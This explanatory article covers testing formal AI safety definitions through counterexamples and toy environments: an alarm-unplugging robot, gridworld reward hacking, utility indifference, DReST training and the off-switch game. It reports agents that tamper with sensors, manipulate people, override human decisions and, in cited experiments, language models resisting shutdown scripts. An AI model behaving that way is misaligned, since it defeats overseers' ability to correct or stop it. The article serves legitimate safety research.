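# Testing formal definitions of AI safety with counterexamples and toy environments

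## What a formal safety definition must do and how it is tested

A formal safety definition is a mathematical condition on an AI agent, its policy, or its objective, proposed as the exact version of an informal safety property. The informal property is called the *target property*. Examples are "the agent lets people switch it off" and "the agent does not deceive its user". People understand these properties well enough to argue about them, but can't prove theorems about them or build them into a training procedure until someone defines exactly what counts as letting or deceiving.

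Engineers regularly write such conditions for machines with a narrow job. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a framework for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, describes the practice as routine in automated controller design but warns that it gets harder as systems work in open-ended settings. Researchers still attempt it in those settings. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) studied whether harmlessness and helpfulness conflict by modelling the question as a game between an attacker, a defender and an AI that gives advice in public. They proved that helping the defender involves a tradeoff as long as the advice stays public. No proof about the game can establish whether "harmless" in the game matches what people mean by the word outside it.

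Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for this kind of replacement, in which an exact concept takes the place of one that is too inexact for the purpose at hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, close to the old one in its intended uses, fruitful for theory and, other things being equal, simple. He also let it depart from the old one where that helped, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. On this view, an explication is judged by how well it serves its purpose, not as correct or incorrect, and that judgment has to be made from outside the formal language. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. His objection matters in practice for safety definitions, because someone is going to rely on the exact version to keep a machine from doing harm, and the machine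 may satisfy that version while doing the harm people had in mind.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Much formal work on agents starts from the Markov decision process, a model of a decision-maker that acts step by step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a suite of small simulated worlds for safety tests, gives the standard version. The model has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a probability distribution gives the chance of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

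A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy produces a history of states and actions with a total reward, and a reinforcement learning agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase that total. A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, and total reward is one of many possible utility functions. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the policy whose histories have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

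### A robot and an alarm

Suppose a robot has to carry drums of solvent across a warehouse, where a floor sensor sets off an alarm when solvent spills. The target property is that nothing spills, and the formal safety definition is "the alarm never rings during the task". A state records where the drums are, whether there is solvent on the floor, whether the alarm has power and how many minutes have passed. The robot can walk, lift drums, put them down, wait and unplug the alarm.

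The robot earns 50 points when the last drum arrives and loses 1 point for every minute until then. The shift ends after 30 minutes regardless. Careful work takes 20 minutes, while careless work takes 8 minutes and, in this toy environment, always causes a spill. Pulling the plug takes 2 minutes.

| Policy | Alarm never rings | Nothing spills | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work carefully | yes | yes | 30 |
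| Work carelessly | no | no | 42 |
| Disable the alarm, then work carelessly | yes | no | 40 |
| Do nothing | yes | yes | −30 |

A *counterexample* to a formal safety definition is a case that satisfies the definition or the target property but not both. A *false pass* satisfies the definition but is unsafe. The table has one, the robot that disables the alarm. A *false alarm* violates the definition but is acceptable. The table has none, but a robot that works carefully on the day when a technician tests the bell would be one.

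Mathematicians sometimes meet counterexamples of this sort too. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), an evaluation of language models on research conjectures, has the assessor of each proposed counterexample consider whether whoever posed the conjecture had implicitly excluded the case, which would make the conjecture misstated rather than refuted. A counterexample to a safety definition always shows that the definition is misstated, because a definition only sets out what a term means and so can't be refuted, though it can fail to fit the intended idea of safety.

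The idle robot satisfies the condition and is safe, so it is not a counterexample. It is also useless, and it comes close to what engineers in formal verification call a vacuous pass, where a condition holds only because the situation it covers never arises. Its safety also depends on the warehouse. If a drum were corroding and due to burst overnight, doing nothing would keep the alarm silent for the whole task but still end in a spill, and the table would have a second false pass.

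The robot now maximizes its reward among the policies that satisfy the condition, which rules out careless work with the alarm on. The remaining policies total 30, 40 and −30 points, and the robot earns the 40 by unplugging the alarm. Without the condition, it would have worked carelessly and left the alarm on, for 42 points. The condition therefore changed the robot's behaviour, but solvent still ends up on the floor and now nobody is alerted to it.

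### Optimization pressure

How much this matters depends on how hard the robot searches. A robot that copies a careful human worker will never consider unplugging the alarm, so "the alarm never rings" may work for years as its safety condition. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a process searches among the options that satisfy a criterion or score well on it. Suppose 1,000 policies satisfy the condition, and exactly one of them, the one that earns the most reward, is a false pass. A robot that picks one of these policies at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false pass. If it draws 100 at random and takes the one with the most reward, the chance is 1 in 10. If it compares all 1,000, it always chooses the false pass. The condition and the share of false passes among the policies that satisfy it are the same in all three cases, and only the amount of search differs.

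It is no great coincidence that the false pass sits at the top. Care costs time. If the reward favours speed, then it favours any policy that gets the alarm's silence without paying for care, and false passes are the policies that do that. (The mathematics of how a proxy and its target come apart under increasing pressure is a subject of its own.)

This is why false passes matter more than false alarms when a strong optimizer will act on the definition. If even one dangerous policy passes and scores best, the optimizer will choose it. When a false alarm excludes an acceptable policy, the designers tend to notice, because the robot is slow or refuses work it could do, and they can loosen the condition. False alarms still matter, because a condition that excludes every useful policy leaves only idleness, and people who need drums moved will stop using it. *An exercise to build intuitions on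 AGI risk* also requires whole safety proposals to be useful as well as safe.

### What a theorem leaves open

Suppose a researcher models the warehouse and leaves out the plug. In that model the alarm rings at every spill, so she can prove in one line that every policy that keeps the alarm silent spills nothing. The proof is valid, but it doesn't protect against the robot in the table, because her model doesn't include that robot's best policy.

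Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, acknowledges this limit in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A proof that an AI design is safe reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. She still thinks a proof is much better than a series of heuristic steps, each of which may hide an assumption. That seems right, because an explicit assumption, such as that the alarm always has power, can be checked.

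A definition can also fail when all its assumptions hold. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth describes engineers who worry that a device leaks secrets by radio, so they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still reads the secrets, because correlation measures only linear dependence. For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio leaks its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows that the internal signal is 0. The engineers defined "no leak" precisely as "zero correlation" and calculated correctly, but the device was a false pass because it met the definition and still leaked secrets.

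Wentworth's repair is to require zero *mutual information* between the two signals, which holds only when they are statistically independent. The radio signal then carries no information about the inside, however cleverly someone analyses it. He uses this case to argue against the common view that every formal stand-in must fail under enough pressure. We can't infer from one success in information theory how often to expect another for concepts like deception or human values, but it does show that repair is not impossible in principle.

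Translating a formula back into words can also be difficult. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) states a safety property in English, translates it into a mathematical predicate and proves that the predicate holds. But the paper acknowledges that one of its mathematical constraints is surprisingly hard to translate back into unambiguous English. Readers need that translation to understand what the proof establishes.

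Researchers disagree about where the evidence that a formal definition fits well should come from. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, says that people in his field are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He expects to find out by thinking and proving theorems, since the powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet. A commenter replied that mathematical rigour is worth little until someone has shown that the model fits, and that it can already be tested on humans and present AI systems. The search for counterexamples can go ahead without settling this disagreement, because they can come from reasoning alone or from running a program.

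### Three ways to look for counterexamples

Of these tests, the thought experiment takes the least work. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce a well-behaved AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. In one of his stories, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a given plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for the plan with the best rating. As with the unplugged alarm, but with more at stake, it finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show a good outcome that isn't real.

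Such stories can be wrong, and Christiano tests them by adding detail. In one story, an AI simulated the physical world atom by atom. That story failed when he noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, but a less extreme version survived. The method is weak because "plausible" has no exact meaning, and because a search that finds nothing may only reflect the limits of the person searching. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* quotes Schneier's law, a security maxim that anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves.

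A builder–breaker exchange has two roles, which two people can take or one person can alternate between. Builder proposes a solution and argues for it, and Breaker looks for a case that defeats it. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives Breaker two jobs, showing that an assumption is implausible and finding a case that meets all the assumptions but still ends badly. In the warehouse example, Builder argues that a silent alarm means a clean floor. Breaker points out that the alarm could be unplugged. Builder adds the condition that the alarm has power throughout, and Breaker responds with a case where the robot spreads a tarpaulin over the floor sensor. The exchange has made progress because Builder now has to make a general claim about sensors.

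Breaker isn't predicting that the robot will do any of this. A commenter on the essay complained that the exchange pushes people to treat speculative dangers as established and to abandon simple training methods that might have worked, when they could run an experiment to see whether the danger arises. The essay's author replied that Builder can answer with experimental evidence. The complaint seems fair for a proposed training method but weaker for a proposed definition, because a single false pass shows that the definition differs from what it is meant to capture, even if any particular robot is unlikely to exploit the difference.

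A toy environment, such as the warehouse, is a decision problem or simulated world small enough to analyse completely, or nearly so. "The alarm never rings" is what computer scientists call a safety property, a statement that some bad thing never happens. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that a single finite run can refute such a statement, but passing tests does not establish it. In the title, $\Pi_1$ stands for "true in every case" and $\Sigma_1$ for "true in at least one". If the possible runs are few enough to list, however, one can check them all, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the system people deploy.

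Gridworlds are toy environments in which an agent moves between the cells of a small grid. Each gridworld in the suite by Leike and colleagues has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. The two functions differ in five of the nine worlds. In one of these, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a reward of 45 points for the corner route and 43 for the longer one, so an agent given only the reward will choose the corner route. That route scores only 35 on performance, compared with 43 for the longer one, because the performance function subtracts 10 points when the box ends up in a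 corner.

Another of the worlds is similar to the alarm. The agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look watered. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms that were recent in 2017, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to use the bucket. They proposed such worlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave safely in more complicated environments. They did not claim that an algorithm that passes is safe, since a test suite can't prove that there are no problems.

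Researchers still use these grids, now with language models as the agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text. The models rarely attempt invalid moves, so trouble with the interface is unlikely to explain a bad score. The prompts give the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but omit the objective, the rewards and any mention of safety. This is meant to reduce the risk that a model recognizes the environment and imitates the safe behaviour associated with it. The algorithms of 2017 could not have had this problem because they had no information beyond their grid.

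## The shutdown button and utility indifference

An AI system is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it, including attempts to switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced this notion in *Corrigibility* and studied it through a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. They chose this case because shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and because an agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to resist it, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. They did not expect anyone to fit real agents with such a button.

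In their setup, the programmers have a normal utility function $U_N$, which is their first attempt to write down what they want and may be wrong. They also have a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine these into one utility function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
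3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes $U_N$.

The toy environment has three steps. The agent takes a first action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that includes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action $a_2$. The first action creates the difficulty because it can change the probability that someone presses the button.

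### Why the payoffs have to match

Suppose the normal task gives the agent a utility of 10, shutdown gives it 2, and people press the button half the time if the agent leaves it alone. The agent's expected utility is then 6. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9 for certain, so it blocks the button.

Raising the utility of shutdown solves the problem only within a limited range. If shutdown has utility $c$, leaving the button alone has expected utility $5 + c/2$. The agent still blocks the button when $c$ is below 8, and it presses the button itself when $c$ is above 10. It leaves the button alone only when $c$ is between 8 and 10, a range that shrinks to the single value 10 as the utility lost by blocking approaches zero. Soares and colleagues proved for their model in general that the agent blocks the button when shutdown's utility is too low and presses it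 when that utility is too high.

They considered rewarding shutdown too highly very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately harm people to make them press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless defends agents that seek shutdown. Such an agent will push its own off-button if it has access to it, so one that worked out how to escape human control would shut down rather than harm anyone. This approach gives up the third desideratum.

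### The correcting term

An agent's prospects change as it works, so a fixed payoff for shutdown won't stay balanced. Soares and colleagues therefore examined *utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, one of their number, which recalculates the payoff for each first action:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{without a press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{after a press}\end{cases}$$

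$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

If the normal task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the correction $f$ is 8, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Blocking the button would lower its utility by 1, to 9, so the agent doesn't block it. Since $f$ depends only on the first action, the agent can no longer change it once someone has pressed the button. The agent then chooses its second action by $U_S$ alone and shuts down, so the first desideratum holds.

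Now suppose a button press reaches the agent's planning software by radio and cuts the power to its motors through a wire. Keeping the wire intact reduces utility by 1. If the wire fails, the motors keep running after a press, and $U_S$ assigns that outcome 0.

| First action | Normal utility, no press | Shutdown utility, press | Correction | Total in either case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
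| Maintain the wire | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Let the wire fail | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent lets the wire fail because the correction fully compensates it for a shutdown that no longer works. A larger penalty in $U_S$ would not change this. If a failed shutdown scored −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will accept any loss of shutdown utility for any gain in normal utility, however small.

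The paper's example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button takes even slightly more work, the agent won't do it, so the fourth desideratum fails completely. This agent is still indifferent to its button in exactly the sense the formula defines, so it is a false pass for anyone who uses that indifference as a formal definition of safe shutdown.

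The second and third desiderata fail in a less obvious way. The agent never gives up utility merely to make a press more or less likely, but it values each action by the average normal utility over the cases without a press, and it can choose which cases those are. Suppose $U_N$ gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average over the unpressed cases is 10. The correction raises the agent's utility in the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit itself to destructive acts whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button then.

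The fifth desideratum holds in a sense, because before any press the agent behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. But such a maximizer would never devote any resources to the wire. Soares and colleagues concluded that creating obedient successors conflicts with pursuing the task normally, and that nobody had specified how many resources an agent should devote to staying stoppable. The amount can't be unlimited, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem and expected the wire problem to be harder.

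### Intervening on the button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) addresses agents' lack of incentive to protect the shutdown mechanism. Holtman designed a safety layer for utility maximizers, tested it in a simulator and proved that agents with the layer have an incentive to protect its key parts. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", and he acknowledges that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

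Taylor's 2016 proposal, *causal indifference*, changes the calculation itself. The agent calculates how well the normal task would go if someone from outside set the button to "not pressed", and how well the shutdown would go if they set it to "pressed", then adds the two scores. The first score replaces a calculation of how well things go in the cases where nobody happens to press the button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference and the earlier methods in a common framework.

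In the wire example, maintaining the wire now scores 9 + 2 = 11 and letting it fail scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the agent maintains the wire. The agent also gains nothing from the arm, because if someone outside sets the button to "not pressed", the coin still lands heads half the time and the normal task is worth 5 with or without the arm.

Causal indifference fails when the agent has some other reason to manipulate people, because removing the incentive to influence the shutdown request does not stop the agent from influencing it as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person prefers shutdown half the time and, if left alone, requests it exactly then. A manipulated person may fail to request it. Manipulation increases the agent's task reward, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, though neither is trying to avoid shutdown. The person's expected utility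 is then −1/4, where 0 is neutral.

Carey and Everitt therefore defined the result they wanted directly. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down. In symbols, $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$, where $H=0$ is the request, $S=0$ is a completed shutdown, and "do" means that the request is set from outside.
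- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be worse off if the agent continues.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the person does not lose on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution means that stopping is worth at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that nobody dared to turn it off.

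The definition distinguishes obedience from shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it should, regardless of what anyone tells it. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still works out what the user really wants and stops at the right times. This chatbot is shutdown aligned, but it fails the user if they come to care simply about being obeyed, whereas a shutdown instructable agent would not.

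An agent that always shuts down immediately meets the vigilance condition vacuously, because it never continues, but it is as useless as the idle robot in the warehouse. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a more troubling case, in which an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the good outweighs the harm, a vigilant person need not request shutdown, so the agent passes.

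They also gave an algorithm that maximizes reward subject to the three conditions, and it returns a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Anyone who could write that function down could build an agent to maximize it and would have little need for the button. Carey and Everitt say so, and treat the definition as a target for methods that only approximate the two conditions. (They also analyse agents that defer because they are uncertain about human preferences, and give a counterexample to those.)

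### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for what these failures have in common. His first theorem, as set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), concerns an agent that can prevent a press of the button, leave the button alone or press it. Thornley makes six assumptions. Five are standard in decision theory, such as transitivity and the principle that a higher chance of a better prospect is better. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. Thornley also proved that patience makes the problem worse, because more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

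Utility indifference avoids the theorem by creating an exact tie between outcomes, but adding anything of value to one outcome breaks the tie. Thornley proposed that agents should instead have incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor value both equally. For example, a person may be unable to rank a year in Lisbon against a new kitchen, even if £10 is added to one of them. If the person valued the two exactly equally, the extra £10 would make that option better.

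His condition is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where "trajectory" means history. The agent may prefer one five-step history to another, but it has no preference between a five-step history and a two-step one. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) hope that such an agent will work well for however long it runs and use no resources to change its running time.

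DReST is a reward function designed to train agents to vary the length of their runs. It was tested in gridworlds where the agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays the end of the run. DReST gives less reward for a run if the agent has repeatedly chosen the same length before. Suppose each earlier run of a given length cuts the reward for that length by a tenth. An agent that has always delayed the end will soon earn more by letting a run end early, and over many runs it does best by mixing the lengths.

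Thornley and colleagues score the agents in two ways. *Neutrality* measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths $l$:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

When the agent can choose between two run lengths, *neutrality* is 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral in training.

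Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. According to their forum summary of the same name, DReST agents scored higher on usefulness than agents trained on a more conventional reward, by 11% with the PPO learning algorithm and 18% with A2C. They then tested the language models in a situation unlike their training, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

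| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before → after | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The last column records only which option is most probable, so its near-perfect results overstate the models' success. These models sample their actions at random from a probability distribution, so they will still use resources to influence their shutdown fairly often. At a constant probability of 0.30, a model would do so at least once in ten independent chances 97% of the time. The proposal requires an agent that never does this, so the training moved the models in the right direction but left them well short of the requirement. The gridworlds also contain no way to build a successor, so they can't test the desideratum that utility indifference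 failed outright.

Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents give up too much reward. Suppose a short run allows at most 1 coin and a long run allows 2. An ordinary agent delays the end and collects 2. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. Both have perfect usefulness, because usefulness only compares an agent with the best it could do in a run of the same length. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The objection seems right about these gridworlds, where a longer run is better. How much it matters elsewhere depends on how often an agent can lengthen its own run and on whether anyone wants it to.

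He also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows that catastrophic AI systems would be hard to switch off, because in the theorem nobody has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes would likewise treat blocking the button unprompted differently from blocking it after an urgent request, which violates Thornley's sixth assumption. The request may also convince the agent that continuing would be disastrous. This reply assumes that the agent cares about what people want or learns from what they say, but the 2015 desiderata were meant for cases where the programmers have got the agent's goals wrong.

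Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. All of these models date from 2025, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

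### Ranked utilities

Another approach is to make shutdown outweigh the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with non-Archimedean utilities, in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers and claims the first implementable framework for corrigibility with provable guarantees.

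Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities. From largest weight to smallest, they reward waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task utility has a fixed maximum and minimum, so the designers can choose weights large enough that it never outweighs the others. Suppose it ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. If waiting for approval scores +1, acting without it scores −1 and the weight on approval is 50, then acting without approval loses 100 points and gains at most 20 on the task. Unlike Carey and Everitt's algorithm, this design secures deference without needing the person's true utility function. The agent waits even if the person makes mistakes. Showing that people benefit still requires assuming vigilance and caution.

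Nayebi's single-round definition of the utility for switch access doesn't penalize an agent for damaging the switch, because it counts every switch as working. Nayebi defines the shutdown region as all the states that result when the agent turns itself off, or when it waits and a person says "off". The switch counts as working if waiting and hearing "off" leads into that region. It always does, because the region includes every such result, even one where the wire is broken and the motors keep running.

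If the region were redefined as the states in which the agent has actually stopped, the formula would protect a working wire. But it penalizes any change in how well the switch is expected to work, including improvements, so the agent would lose as much by repairing a broken wire as by breaking a good one. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them.

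Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds, with utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly. The theorem limits the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which means that a reward one round later counts $\gamma$ times as much as one now. Each safety margin has to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

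where the $\alpha$s are the five weights in descending order and $B$ is the limit on the task utility. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always less than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which makes $\gamma$ less than 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because they raise both sides. The theorem thus covers only agents that value a reward two rounds away at less than about 1% of its present value, and an agent that cares so little about the future has little reason to resist shutdown in the first place.

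Successors obey in this framework because Nayebi defines the action that creates them so that they inherit all five utilities. This definition assumes the fourth desideratum and leaves designers to enforce it. If an attacker rewrites a successor, someone has to check the new version, and Nayebi proved that no algorithm can do this for every agent and environment. One can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if an arbitrary program eventually halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. The check is feasible over a limited number of steps, so an auditor could certify a successor only for that many steps.

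## The off-switch game and the assumptions it needs

Utility indifference tries to make an agent not care whether someone presses its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a reason to leave the decision to a person. The robot in the game tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns that it was probably about to do something bad.

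The game lasts one round. The robot is considering a single action, whose utility to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- *Act at once*, bypassing the human, for a utility of $U$.
- *Switch itself off*, for a utility of 0.
- *Wait*, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

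This is a simple case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, which the same four researchers defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. In a CIRL game, a human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. Only the human observes $\theta$, but both know the probability distribution it comes from. The robot always aims to maximize the human's reward, but its belief about $\theta$ can change. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

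### Why waiting pays

A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting therefore gives $U$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is $\max(U,0)$ in either case. This is never less than $U$ or 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage over the better of those two options is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0).$$

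The advantage is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average. Waiting is worth 9.5, because a rational human blocks the action when it is worth −20. The robot gains 1 point on average by waiting, even though it is 95% sure the human will say yes.

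The gain from waiting depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the human pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it couldn't exceed the higher of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. A mistake loses 10 points when the action is good and 20 when it is bad, so waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.5$e$ − $e$, or 9.5 − 10.5$e$. This falls below 8.5 when $e$ exceeds 1/10.5, so the robot overrides a human who errs more than about 9.5% of the time.

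| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Highest error rate at which waiting is best | Choice above that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14$e$ | 3/7, about 43% | Switch off |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5$e$ | about 9.5% | Act at once |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1$e$ | about 2% | Act at once |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10$e$ | 0% | Act at once |

At 0.6, acting at once loses 2 points on average, so the robot compares waiting with switching off. It tolerates a much less reliable human, and if it stops waiting, it shuts down. The danger is in the lower rows of the table, where a more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes, and a robot that is certain the action is good ignores any human who might be wrong.

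Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error than a fixed $e$, in which the human makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they find that

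$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of utility $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is its slope, which measures how closely the decision follows the utility. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's information, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often, but at random.

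Designers could make the robot wait more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The robot can also make mistakes. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that can book a hotel for a user. The assistant believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If a noisy microphone sometimes turns "yes" into "no" and vice versa, an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking worse than booking at once, even if the user is perfectly rational.

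Neth also doubts that such an assistant would always value free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent should, but his theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, so a sophisticated agent would give some probability to updating wrongly. Such an agent can rationally refuse free information.

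### A sign error in the reward function

So far the robot has considered the right set of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines what happens when programmers get that set wrong. In its games, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human knows its value. After hearing the human's recommendation, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth $2-52\theta$. In 10% of cases, a sign error by the programmers makes the robot believe the risky option is worth $2+52\theta$.

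| Value of the risky option | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the human | 2 | −50 |
| According to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the correct reward function needs the human's advice and follows it, but a faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The human loses 50 when the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which happens 5% of the time. Even with ideal advice, the human's average result is −1.05.

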